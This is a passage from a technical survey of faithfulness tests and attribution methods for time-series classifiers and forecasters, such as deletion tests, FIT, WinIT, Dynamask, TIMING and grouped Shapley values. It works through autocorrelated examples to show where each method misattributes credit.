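Integrated gradients came second on two data sets and did worse than random on the third. On the brain-wave data, accuracy dropped sharply once the networks received all the steps. The paper attributes this to steps that count against the correct class. Leakage through the mask might also contribute, because a weaker network could learn to recover the explained network's prediction from the pattern of zeros.

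Another approach measures the effect of deletion on models other than the one being explained. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* gives the altered series to a committee of independently trained "referee" classifiers and records how much accuracy they lose. The loss shows whether the deleted steps are useful to classifiers in general, but not whether the explained model uses them. A faithful attribution for model B, which forecasts from lag 2, would fail this test if the referees all worked like model A, because deleting lag 2 would not affect them.

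F-Fidelity tries to avoid both off-distribution inputs and leakage. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of each input. The copy learns to handle missing values, and because the gaps are random, they carry no information about the class. F-Fidelity then deletes a random selection of the top-ranked cells, never more than a share β of all cells in the input. With 600 time steps, 17 sensors and β = 0.1, for example, the test would delete at most 1,020 of the 10,200 cells.

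To check the method, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into integrated-gradients scores, so that the correct ranking of the attributions was the order of their noise levels. On a data set of boiler faults, they tested how well each method recovered this ranking when it deleted the low-ranked inputs. The rank correlation was 0.86 for F-Fidelity, 0.36 for retraining and 0.22 for the plain test. On a second data set, of human activity, all three recovered the overall ranking perfectly.

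This is good evidence that F-Fidelity detects noise. It is much weaker evidence that F-Fidelity detects errors that follow the autocorrelation, such as a smooth curve over unused lags, because none of the degraded attributions had such errors. Fine-tuning may also change which inputs the model uses. If model A were often given windows without lag 1 during fine-tuning, it would do best to learn to use lag 2 when lag 1 is missing. Deleting lag 1 would then raise the fine-tuned copy's error to about 0.34, as with retraining, while the original model would make much larger errors.

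### Replacing whole stretches

Deleting several consecutive steps makes the missing values harder to recover than deleting a single step. With ρ = 0.9, the values on either side of an eleven-step gap explain only 44% of the middle step's variance, compared with 89.5% when that step alone is missing.

But longer stretches make the test less sensitive to the details of an attribution. Šimić and colleagues divide each series into regions and rank the regions by average score. Suppose a model uses only lag 5, and lags 4 to 6 form one region. An attribution that gives lag 5 a score of 1 and one that gives each of the three lags ⅓ have the same region average, so they get the same result. The test can't detect credit spread to lags the model doesn't use within a region.

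Larger regions can also favour smooth maps. When Šimić and colleagues increased the region size from 2.5% to 10% of the series, GradCAM rose to first among the methods for convolutional networks. They suggest that its blurry maps capture large regions better.

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of the test on nine attribution methods. One replaces single steps in ranked order and averages the model's probability for the class over all the replacements. The other replaces one stretch centred on the highest-ranked step and records the drop. GradCAM and a variant of it did best on the single-step version but scored comparatively low on the stretch version.

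This result need not contradict the one with larger regions, because the two stretch tests use different information. The test in Löffler and colleagues depends only on the position of the highest score, and a blurry map may be right about the general area while its peak is a little off. They warn that each version of the test favours attributions that suit its way of deleting inputs, and that deleting a stretch is a poor choice when the important steps are far apart.

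### Deletion scores against planted masks

Synthetic data make it possible to run a deletion test on attributions and compare them with a mask. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* did both on eight data sets. Each series has 150 steps of white noise with one shape added at a random position: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four data sets, the classes differ in the height of the shape, 1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. In the other four, they differ in its length, 30 steps for class 0 and 60 for class 1.

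The researchers trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series per data set. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on pulses of different height, where it was 72%. They computed gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion scores for 300 test series. For the deletion test, they replaced as many steps as the planted shape contained, with either zeros or fresh noise, and calculated the degradation score. To compare the attributions with the mask, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that random scores get 0 and perfect ones get 1.

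The two measures often disagreed. The attributions were better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets when judged by the mask, but better for class 0 in six when judged by the degradation score. Within each data set and class, the average rank correlation between the two measures lay between −0.18 and 0.29. An analyst with only the deletion scores could therefore have learned little about which attributions had found the planted shape.

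Averaging over the two networks hides a large difference between them. These are some of the individual results, with zeros as the replacement:

| Network, data and method | Mask score, class 0 | Mask score, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, sine height, gradient | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| ResNet, sine height, occlusion | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
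| InceptionTime, pulse length, gradient | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| InceptionTime, pulse length, occlusion | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The measures contradict each other for ResNet and agree for InceptionTime. Excluding the level shifts, where both measures were low, the average degradation score is higher for class 0 in all six remaining data sets for ResNet, but higher for class 1 in four of the six for InceptionTime. Much of the contradiction therefore comes from ResNet, which suggests that the two networks had learned to recognise the shapes differently.

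Autocorrelation in the background can't be the cause, because white noise has none, and replacing a background step with fresh noise still gives a realistic series. However, the planted shapes are smooth, so a faithful attribution may cover only a few of their steps. The researchers acknowledge that a network may legitimately rely on sparse markers, such as the points where a level changes.

Standardisation may also have created a shortcut outside the mask, as it might in the xaitimesynth example. If the researchers standardised each series separately, the steps outside a level shift would average about −0.31 when the shift lasts 30 steps and −0.57 when it lasts 60. This would fit the mask scores for level shifts of different lengths. Several of those scores were below zero, which is worse than random.

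The study therefore shows that a deletion score is a poor substitute for a comparison with a mask, but it doesn't show which better reflects what the networks used. It also covers only short series with a single shape and three general-purpose attribution methods.

### Beating a random order

Deletion tests depend only on the order of the scores. For the earlier model that outputs lag 1, now with a window of 24 lags and ρ = 0.9, conditional Shapley values give 74% of the credit to unused lags. But they rank lag 1 first, so their degradation score is 23/24, or 0.96, the highest possible. Interventional values, which give lag 1 all the credit, get the same score.

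A ranking can score well without using any information about the model. Suppose the model outputs lag 2 instead, and an analyst ranks the lags from newest to oldest. This ranking puts an unused lag first but still scores 21/24, or 0.88, while a random order averages 0. Many forecasting models rely mainly on recent values, so any attribution that fades with age, as the autocorrelation function does, can easily beat a random order.

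*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) applied both tests to a convolutional network that forecasts the next 16 days of grocery sales from the last 90. The network was trained on 174,685 series, one for each store and product pair, and the tests used a random sample of 30. The average gap between the attribution's curve and the random curve was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003). Repeating the tests with four other random seeds gave similar gaps.

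The average gap is therefore very unlikely to be zero, but the gap varied widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the attribution does worse than a random order on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn acknowledges this spread and draws a conclusion only about the population of series as a whole. The study covers only one data set and one forecaster.

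It is also unclear which attributions passed the tests. The paper proposes a method that reveals whole groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes. The tests rank individual positions, and the random seeds control the background sample for SHAP, so the tests probably evaluated a separate set of SHAP scores. If so, the results provide little evidence about the proposed method. The method's contributions add up exactly to the forecast for any order of groups, so the exact sum is not evidence of faithfulness.

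Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, set a stricter rule than a gap in the average. They explained a large pretrained forecaster, MOMENT, by scoring the latest 128 lags for each of 72 steps ahead. For each forecast step, they replaced the top-ranked lags with the data set's mean. The attribution passed if the forecast changed by at least a minimum percentage and by clearly more than when they replaced random or bottom-ranked lags. The paper doesn't give the two thresholds or the number of lags replaced. These are the percentages of forecast steps that passed:

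| Method | Weather | Electricity transformer | Influenza-like illness | Exchange rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 7.4 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| Attention weights | 54.2 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 83.8 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 99.1 | 44.4 | 67.6 |
| NVExplain, without local models | 96.3 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 88.9 |
| NVExplain, with local models | 72.1 | 96.8 | 50.6 | 59.9 |

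NVExplain measures how much the forecaster's internal representation changes each time the window moves forward by one step. In the version without local models, a lag's score is a running total of these changes, weighted by age. The changes are never negative, so the total can only rise or stay level from one end of the 128 lags to the other. The top-ranked lags therefore form a single unbroken block at one end of the range, whatever the model has learned. The formula as written ranks the oldest lags highest, but Li and colleagues describe the plot as concentrated on recent lags, so their code probably counts in the other direction. In that case, this version, which has the best pass rate on three of the four data sets, selects the same lags as a rule that simply takes the most recent ones.

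Deleting consecutive lags from an autocorrelated series also tends to change the forecast more than deleting scattered ones, even when all the lags are equally important. Neighbouring values tend to be on the same side of the mean, so the effects of replacing them with the mean add up. If a model averages 128 lags with equal weight and ρ is 0.9, replacing ten consecutive lags typically changes the forecast 1.8 times as much as replacing ten random ones. In white noise, the two changes would typically be the same size. Comparing the top block with a block from the bottom of the ranking removes this effect. NVExplain's control includes such a block, but the paper doesn't explain how it combines that block with the random lags.

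The pass rates are preliminary results for a single forecaster, and the 72 forecast steps aren't independent tests, because forecasts for neighbouring steps are usually similar. Li and colleagues conclude that the selected lags causally affect the predictions. That is reasonable for the block as a whole, since replacing it changed the forecast, but it doesn't show that the model uses each lag in the block, or that the scores measure how much it relies on each one.

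These tests would be more informative if they also compared attributions with two rankings that don't require access to the model, one ordering lags from newest to oldest and the other by the size of their autocorrelation. An attribution can beat a random order by reflecting only the autocorrelation of the series, but it must contain some information about the particular forecaster to beat both of these rankings.

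## Methods that replace a removed value with a plausible one

Replacing a reading with zero or the series mean often creates a jump that the real series would never make. Several methods try to avoid this by estimating the likely value from other readings in the series and running the model with that estimate instead. They differ in which readings they use for the estimate and in how they turn the change in output into a score. All of them can miss important readings in an autocorrelated series, because a good estimate is close to the real value and the output may hardly change even if the model depends on that reading.

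### FIT and WinIT: estimates from the past

FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, is a method for models that update their prediction whenever new readings arrive, such as a running estimate of a patient's risk of death. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, define the score of a set S of variables at time t as

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t \,\|\, p_{t,S}\bigr).$$

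Here p_t is the model's predicted distribution at time t, p_{t−1} is the one before it, and p_{t,S} is the prediction when only the variables in S are known at time t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term measures how much the prediction changed when the new readings arrived, and the second measures how much of that change S leaves unexplained.

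To calculate p_{t,S}, Tonekaboni and colleagues train a generator, a recurrent network that predicts the next readings from the past. They draw values for the variables outside S, run the model on each draw and average the outputs. This assumes that the readings at one step follow a joint normal distribution given the past, and that the generator has learned that distribution well.

A single series has no other variables to fill in, so the second term is zero and the score is the distance between two successive predictions. If the last two readings are equal, model A, which predicts 0.9 × lag 1, makes the same forecast twice. FIT then gives the latest reading a score of zero, even though the forecast depends only on that reading.

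The first published results for FIT depended on a similar choice. In the State data set, a hidden state determines which of two variables sets the label. FIT had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.17, and no other method exceeded 0.04. But the answer key marked a variable as important only when the state changed, which is when FIT's first term tends to be large. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) used a version of the same data and marked the deciding variable at every step. FIT then scored at most 0.70, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients.

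FIT also scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, propose WinIT to capture delayed effects. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at time b when generated values replace all of a variable's readings from time a to time b. The importance of the reading at time a is

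$$I(a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b),$$

with i(b+1, b) counted as zero. WinIT averages this over the predictions that follow the reading, up to a chosen window length.

To test this, Leung and colleagues built a dataset in which the label changes two steps after a spike. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.80 without the delay and 0.002 with it. WinIT's was near 1 in both cases. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, scored 0.88 with the delay.

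The subtraction is meant to isolate one reading, but it doesn't fully succeed in an autocorrelated series. Suppose a model outputs lag 2 of the AR(1) series with ρ = 0.9 and variance 1, and the generator is perfect. Removing lags 1 and 2 means estimating lag 2 from lag 3. Removing lag 3 as well means estimating it from lag 4, which is harder, so the output changes more and lag 3 gets the difference. For a single forecast, with the change measured as an absolute difference, the average scores are 0 for lag 1, 0.35 for lag 2, 0.12 for lag 3 and 0.08 for lag 4. (The three-model study reported zero for an unused older lag, so its implementation may have differed.)

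The generator can also reintroduce the jumps it was meant to prevent. Leung and colleagues fit a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance to each variable's next few steps, which makes the noise at successive steps independent. For the AR(1) series, the difference between the ninth and tenth generated values would have a variance of about 1.7, against 0.2 in the real series.

### Dynamask and its successors: masks with a replacement

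Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, scores all the readings at once. It gives each reading a mask value m between 0 and 1 and runs the model on

$$m\,x + (1-m)\,\mu,$$

where μ is a moving average of the readings around x. A variant uses only past readings, and another blurs the series instead. An optimiser then looks for the mask that changes the output least while keeping only a chosen fraction of the readings. An optional penalty discourages sudden changes in the mask over time. Two separate lags cost twice as much under this penalty as one unbroken block, which encourages the mask to include unused lags between them.

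This replacement works only if a local average removes the information in a reading. It removes very little when ρ is high, partly because the average includes the reading itself. With one neighbour on each side and ρ = 0.9, the average squared difference between a reading and its replacement is 0.42/9 = 0.047. Averaging over eleven steps raises it to only 0.18. Masking a lag that the model uses can therefore leave the model's output almost unchanged, which may be why Dynamask's score for a used lag was close to zero in the three-model study.

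In its main test with a known answer, Dynamask explained a function of inputs from an autoregressive moving-average process. The function summed the squares of a few of these inputs. When only a few variables mattered, the area under the recall curve was 0.58 for Dynamask and between 0.14 and 0.16 for four standard methods, including occlusion. But the standard methods had almost perfect precision, and their recall was probably low because their scores were uneven in size. An input near zero adds almost nothing to a sum of squares, so a low score for it is reasonable. Dynamask pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, which this measure rewards.

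Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, argues that a local average is a poor replacement when a series has long-range patterns. If a series has a spike at regular intervals, blurring one of them creates a gap in the pattern, and the model may react to the gap. A better replacement would be another spike. Enguehard's method, known as Extrmask, therefore trains a recurrent network to produce the replacement r(x), together with the mask, by minimising

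$$\lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert r(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x),\, f(mx + (1-m)\,r(x))\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the mask small, and the last keeps the model's output close to the original. Without the middle term, the network could copy the whole series and the mask could be zero everywhere.

The middle term only partly prevents this. Suppose the model outputs one lag with value x, and both weights are 1, as in Enguehard's experiments. Keeping the lag adds 1 to the objective, while copying it through the replacement network adds |x|. In a standardised, normally distributed series, |x| is below 1 about 68% of the time, so copying usually adds less, and the only lag the model uses gets a mask value of zero. This assumes the network is flexible enough to copy single values. The objective also pulls the replacement towards zero and towards whatever preserves the output,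 but nothing in it makes the replacement realistic.

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) makes the related criticism that learned replacements may be off-distribution. Its method, ContraLSP, uses contrastive learning to move the replacements closer to contrasting samples while keeping them within the range of the data. This makes the replacement less of an estimate of the missing value and more of a counterfactual, a version of the series that could have led to a different prediction.

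### TIMING: holding stretches of real data fixed

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline shrinks the whole window towards zero at once, so the relations between neighbouring values stay the same along the path. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, see this as a limitation, because the calculation never shows how the model behaves when those relations break down. They also worry that the shrunken windows are off-distribution. Their method holds randomly chosen stretches at their real values and shrinks only the rest. The score of step t is

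$$x_t\;\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(z(\alpha))}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha\right],$$

where z(α) equals x on the held stretches and αx elsewhere. The average runs over random choices that leave step t free to shrink. In the main experiments, each choice held 50 stretches of 10 to 48 steps, spread over all the variables.

TIMING needs no generator. An unused lag always scores zero because its gradient is zero, and being predictable doesn't lower a used lag's score. If the model outputs lag 2, then lag 2's score equals its value, as with ordinary integrated gradients.

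TIMING's scores no longer add up to the model's output, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. For the model that multiplies lag 1 by lag 2, with values 2 and 1, ordinary integrated gradients gives each lag a score of 1. If TIMING holds the other lag fixed half of the time, each lag's score averages 1.5, and the total of 3 exceeds the output of 2.

It is less clear that holding stretches fixed makes the windows more realistic. A shrunken AR(1) window is too smooth, but it has no jumps. At the start of TIMING's path, a held stretch borders on zeros, so the difference at the border has a variance of 1 instead of 0.2. The measured gain from using stretches was also small on hospital records. Jang and colleagues replaced the 50 highest-ranked readings with zeros, one at a time, and added up the changes in the predicted probabilities. The total was 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.354 when the method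 held single readings at random and 0.366 for TIMING. TIMING's gain over integrated gradients was much larger on a data set of boiler faults, where a similar test gave 1.58 and 0.75 respectively.

### Autorelevance functions

Cardenas and colleagues apply the idea of a plausible replacement directly to forecasters that use only lags. To calculate the autorelevance of lag h, they:

1. Forecast each value in a test period with the trained model.
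2. Predict lag h from the other lags in the window, using a linear regression.
3. Substitute this prediction for the real lag h, leave the other lags alone and forecast again.
4. Average the squared difference between the two forecasts:

$$\mathrm{ARF}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \bigl(\hat{y}_t - \hat{y}_{t,h}\bigr)^2,$$

where ŷ_{t,h} is the forecast after the substitution and n is the number of forecasts. A second version measures how much the squared forecast error grows. In both versions, an unused lag scores exactly zero, however good or bad the replacement is.

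Cardenas and colleagues also propose a *partial* autorelevance function, which is a Shapley value. Its value function v(S) is the reduction in squared error, compared with setting every lag to the mean, when the lags in S are known and estimates replace the others. They rescale the scores to add up to 1.

This version does give credit to unused lags. For model A with two lags and ρ = 0.9, knowing lag 1 reduces the error by 0.81, and knowing only lag 2 still reduces it by 0.656 because lag 2 helps to estimate lag 1. After rescaling, lag 1 scores 0.60 and lag 2 scores 0.40. The names are a little confusing because the plain autorelevance function, which keeps all the other lags fixed, is the one closer to partial autocorrelation.

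The main results replace the missing lag with the forecasting model's own prediction from older values, instead of using the replacement in step 2. Cardenas and colleagues found this more informative for nonlinear series and complex models, while the two replacements gave similar results in simple linear examples. They warn that a poor forecaster will produce poor replacements and misleading scores. For example, model B predicts 0.81 × lag 2. Lag 2 would score 0.125 with the best possible forecast of the missing value, but it scores 0.226 with model B's own, less accurate forecast, even though the model uses lag 2 in the same way in both cases.

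Cardenas and colleagues also scored an automatically selected linear model on the simulated series with coefficients of 0.4, 0 and −0.5, where lags 1 and 3 had scored highest for a recurrent network. Lags 1 and 3 again stood out in the autorelevance function, and lag 2 scored near zero. Some other lags had small nonzero scores in the partial version, as expected from a Shapley value of this kind.

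For a linear model, the expected score is the squared coefficient times the average squared error of the replacement. If the model has the true coefficients and each lag is replaced with its best forecast from older values, the simulation's noise standard deviation of 0.5 gives expected scores of 0.04, 0 and 0.0625 for lags 1 to 3. Replacing each lag with the mean would give 0.070, 0 and 0.109. The forecast lowers the scores of the used lags by only 43% compared with the mean, because this series is hard to predict. In the AR(1) series with ρ = 0.9, the reduction would be 81%. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the method can recognise an unused lag, but it only mildly tests whether the method can recognise a used lag that is easy to predict.

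The nonlinear series depends on lags 1, 12 and 13, with weights that change with the sign of lag 12. Cardenas and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a window of 48 lags, and both functions identified the three correct lags. The pattern was clearest when the scores measured forecast error. But this doesn't show that the network had learned the nonlinear rule, because the seasonal linear model they fitted uses the same three lags and had a slightly lower test error (0.470, compared with 0.479 for the network).

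Cardenas and colleagues also used monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960, after removing the trend and the yearly pattern. Lags 1, 12 and 13 received high scores for a linear model, as its structure would suggest. For the network, lag 9 also received a high score. The researchers write that the network forecasts less well than the linear model, but their appendix lists a lower test error for the network. Since nobody knows which lags the network uses, the score for lag 9 could be an error or a correct finding.

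### Why a predictable lag scores low

The deletion example with a model that outputs lag 2 applies to these scores. With ρ = 0.9 and variance 1, lag 2 gets a score of 1 if it is replaced with the mean, but only 0.105 if it is replaced with its best prediction from both neighbours, although the model depends entirely on that lag.

How much the score falls depends on the autocorrelation and on the replacement:

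| ρ | Mean | Best forecast from older lags | Best prediction from both neighbours | Average of lags 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

Replacing a lag with its best prediction from the other lags reduces some scores more than others, which matters because analysts mostly compare lags with each other. Lag 1 has a neighbour on only one side, so its prediction has an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.105 for lag 2. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 × lag 1 + 0.6 × lag 2. Replacing each lag with the mean gives scores of 0.25 and 0.36. Replacing each with its best prediction gives 0.048 and 0.038, which reverses the ranking. A forecast from older values avoids this particular reversal because it is equally accurate for both lags.

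The distortion can be larger when a model has several kinds of input. Consider a model whose output is lag 2 of the autocorrelated series plus 0.4 times an unpredictable input with the same variance. The unpredictable input scores 0.16 and lag 2 scores 0.105. A planner could conclude that past demand matters less than the other input, even though past demand has more than twice the weight.

These low scores measure how much worse a forecast would get if a reading went missing and software filled the gap sensibly, which a grid engineer may want to know. They would badly understate the damage if the meter sent a wrong value instead. To separate the two cases, an analyst can divide each score by the average squared difference between the lag and its replacement. For a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient, whatever the autocorrelation. For a neural network, the result is only a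 rough guide, because when ρ is high it measures the response to small changes, much as a gradient does.

### Comparisons between the methods

Published comparisons differ on which of these methods works best. Leung et al. and Jang et al. both used MIMIC-III hospital records to explain models that predict death. In Leung et al.'s study, replacing the 50 readings that WinIT ranked highest reduced the model's area under the ROC curve by 0.099, compared with 0.020 for integrated gradients. In Jang et al.'s study, integrated gradients scored 0.342 on the cumulative measure, ahead of Extrmask (0.204), Dynamask (0.052), WinIT (0.020) and FIT (0.015).

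These results come from different deletion tests. Leung and colleagues replaced each deleted reading along with every later reading of the same variable, which they acknowledge penalises methods that favour recent readings. Jang and colleagues replaced single readings with zero, which is also the baseline of integrated gradients and TIMING.

The State data might seem to offer firmer ground because the deciding variable is known. Yet the area under the precision curve for the same method varies greatly between the studies by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), Enguehard (2023) and Jang and colleagues (2025):

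| Method | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Extrmask | – | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Dynamask performs far better than DeepLIFT and LIME in the first study and far worse in the third, possibly because the networks and the details of the data differed. The treatment of tied scores can also change Dynamask's results a great deal, because nearly all its scores are 0 or 1. Leung and colleagues found that its area under the precision-recall curve on their version of the data was 0.278 with one way of drawing the curve and 0.038 with another.

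The State data are also a strange choice for testing how methods handle dependence over time. In the version Jang and colleagues describe, the probabilities for the next state are 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the current state is, and the readings depend only on the state at that step. The series therefore has no autocorrelation, and a generator can learn nothing from earlier readings.

The TIMING study tested only classifiers, but *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) also includes forecasters. TimeSAE trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each window with a small number of active "concepts" and then rebuilds the window from them. Training also keeps the output of the model being explained on the rebuilt window close to its output on the real one. TimeSAE removes information by switching off the relevant concepts and rebuilding the window from the rest. The replacement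 is therefore plausible only if the decoder still produces realistic series when some concepts are missing.

Oublal and colleagues measure faithfulness by the squared change in the model's output after the removal. These are some of their results for PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, on two data sets from electricity transformers:

| Method | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.95 |
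| Dynamask | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| WinIT | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| TIMING | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| TimeSAE | 2.12 | 2.09 |

Here WinIT and Dynamask beat integrated gradients, the reverse of what Jang and colleagues found for classifiers. But a large change in output is weak evidence of faithfulness unless every method removes the same amount, and the score's definition doesn't ensure this. The definition also relies on switching off concepts, which the other methods don't have. The faithfulness and area under the precision-recall curve reported for TimeSAE on ETTh1 (2.12 and 0.741) are identical to those reported for it on a synthetic classification data set, so one pair may be mislabelled.

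Few other studies test these methods on forecasters. Cardenas and colleagues compare only their own measures and replacements. The three-model study of 2026 includes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, but its windows contain only two lags, so no lag has a neighbour on both sides. None of these comparisons raises the autocorrelation while keeping the forecaster fixed.

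## Explaining groups of lags and departures from the usual pattern

Neighbouring lags can substitute for each other, so the score of a single lag often depends on chance during training. The transition tensor would split scores more finely, by source and target variable. The methods in this section instead score coarser units, such as a block of lags, a departure from the usual daily pattern or a whole cycle.

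### Why a block's score is steadier

In the earlier regression on 100 windows with ρ = 0.9, each of the two coefficients had a standard error of 0.1, and their errors had a correlation of −0.9. The errors therefore mostly cancel when the coefficients are added:

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 - 2(0.9)(0.1^2)} = 0.045.$$

When both lags equal 1, this sum is the interventional score of the pair, so the pair's score varies less than half as much as either lag's. The advantage grows with the autocorrelation. In an AR(1) process with variance 1, each coefficient has a variance of 1/n regardless of ρ, while the sum has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)/n.

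The errors cancel only when the two lags have similar values. When lag 1 is 1 and lag 2 is −1, the pair's score is the difference between the coefficients, which has a standard error of 0.195. Such windows are rare in this series, so the typical error over all windows is smaller for the pair (0.062) than for a single lag (0.1).

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) defines a Shapley value for groups by treating each group of inputs as one player. The formula is the same as for single inputs, with groups in place of inputs, and v(T) is the expected output when every input in the groups T is known. All the lags in a block therefore become known together. Grouping also reduces computation, because four 12-hour blocks have 16 subsets, compared with about 280 trillion for 48 single lags.

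Adding up single-lag scores generally gives a different answer from scoring the group as a whole. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent. Neighbouring blocks of an autocorrelated series are not independent, but interventional values require only that the model be such a sum.

### What a block's score hides

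A block of lags 1 to 6 gets full interventional credit whether the model outputs lag 1 or lag 6, so the score can't be used to tell which lag the model uses. Contributions can also cancel, so a block can have a low score even if the model uses it. The sensor model described earlier has weights of 0.84 and −0.76, and when both lags equal 1, the pair scores only 0.08.

With conditional values, credit still leaks from one block to the next. Take the model that outputs lag 1, with 24 lags all equal to 1 and ρ = 0.9, and divide the window into four blocks:

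| Lags | Sum of single-lag conditional values | Conditional group value | Interventional group value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 13 to 18 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 19 to 24 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

The single-lag scores gave 74% of the credit to unused lags. Grouping appears to reduce this to 33%, but mainly because lags 2 to 6 are now in the same bar as lag 1. The three blocks that the model never uses receive slightly more credit than the sum of their single-lag scores, and the plot still shows a fading memory.

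The position of the boundary matters too. If a model outputs lag 7 and the window has two blocks of six, the conditional values are 0.45 for lags 1 to 6 and 0.55 for lags 7 to 12, because lag 6 predicts lag 7 so well. Jullum and colleagues accept this kind of credit, since their version of the axiom for players that contribute nothing requires a group to score zero only if it contributes neither directly nor through inputs it correlates with. They suggest grouping inputs by type or by how strongly they depend on each other, and comparing several groupings, since no single one is correct.

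### Lag groups in shapr

*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) is an R package for conditional Shapley values with a separate function for forecasts, `explain_forecast()`. The user supplies the series, the number of lags to explain and the forecast horizon, and gets a set of scores for each step ahead. By default, each variable gets one score for all its lags. Setting `group_lags` to `FALSE` gives each lag its own score.

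One example forecasts daily temperature from its last two values, using a linear model fitted to 729 days. The baseline is the average temperature, 15.3. For the first forecast, lag 1 scores −5.98 and lag 2 scores −4.67, and adding these to the baseline gives the forecast of 4.65. The default grouping would combine the two lags into a single score of −10.65, which is the forecast minus the baseline. The default is therefore uninformative for a forecaster with only one series.

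Jullum and colleagues conclude from the separate scores that the first lag has the stronger effect, but these scores don't show how strongly their model uses the second lag. Their score for lag 2 is 78% of the score for lag 1. In model A, which ignores lag 2, the conditional score of lag 2 is still 82% of lag 1's when the two lags are equal. For a linear model like theirs, the coefficients would show how strongly the model uses each lag.

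The default makes more sense with several variables, as in a second example that adds wind speed to the temperature model. Past temperature scores −8.90 for the first day ahead and −8.59 for the second, while wind speed scores −1.05 and −2.11. The wind-speed group includes values from the forecast period as well as a lag, so its score doesn't reflect past values alone.

A user can score blocks of time by defining groups in the package's general `explain()` function, which also handles time-series models but takes more work to set up. *TempShap* (2026) lists windows of adjacent steps and segments of a single variable among the units other methods use.

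*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) chooses the groups automatically. It first groups variables that depend on each other, then cuts each group's series wherever its distribution seems to change. On synthetic data, the overlap between the highlighted regions and the planted patterns was 24.4% higher than for the best alternative.

Autocorrelation could cause the method to cut a series where its distribution hasn't changed. The method accepts a cut if the difference between the two sides is larger than in most random reorderings of the readings. This comparison is fair only if all orders are equally likely when there is no real change. In an AR(1) series with ρ = 0.9, the average of 24 consecutive readings has about 12 times the variance it would have in white noise, so slow wandering can look like a change in distribution. A minimum segment length and a cap on the number of segments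 limit the number of false cuts, but they don't correct the threshold.

### Rankings from refitted forecasters

In *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting*, Pizarroso Gonzalo (2026) tested grouping directly on forecasters that use lags. The forecasters were a random forest, an LSTM and a transformer similar to Informer, and the data was synthetic, with known drivers. Only the abstract is public, because the repository of Comillas, a Spanish university, restricts access to the paper. The abstract doesn't give the sizes of the lag groups, the number of refits or most of the numerical results.

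The SHAP rankings of single lags were unstable when the models were refitted with small changes. Ranking blocks of lags instead raised the rank correlation between refits by up to 0.23 for the tree models. The lists of top-ranked inputs also overlapped more, but partly because there are fewer blocks than lags to choose from. Two random choices of three lags out of 48 share 6% of their members on average, compared with 50% for three blocks out of six.

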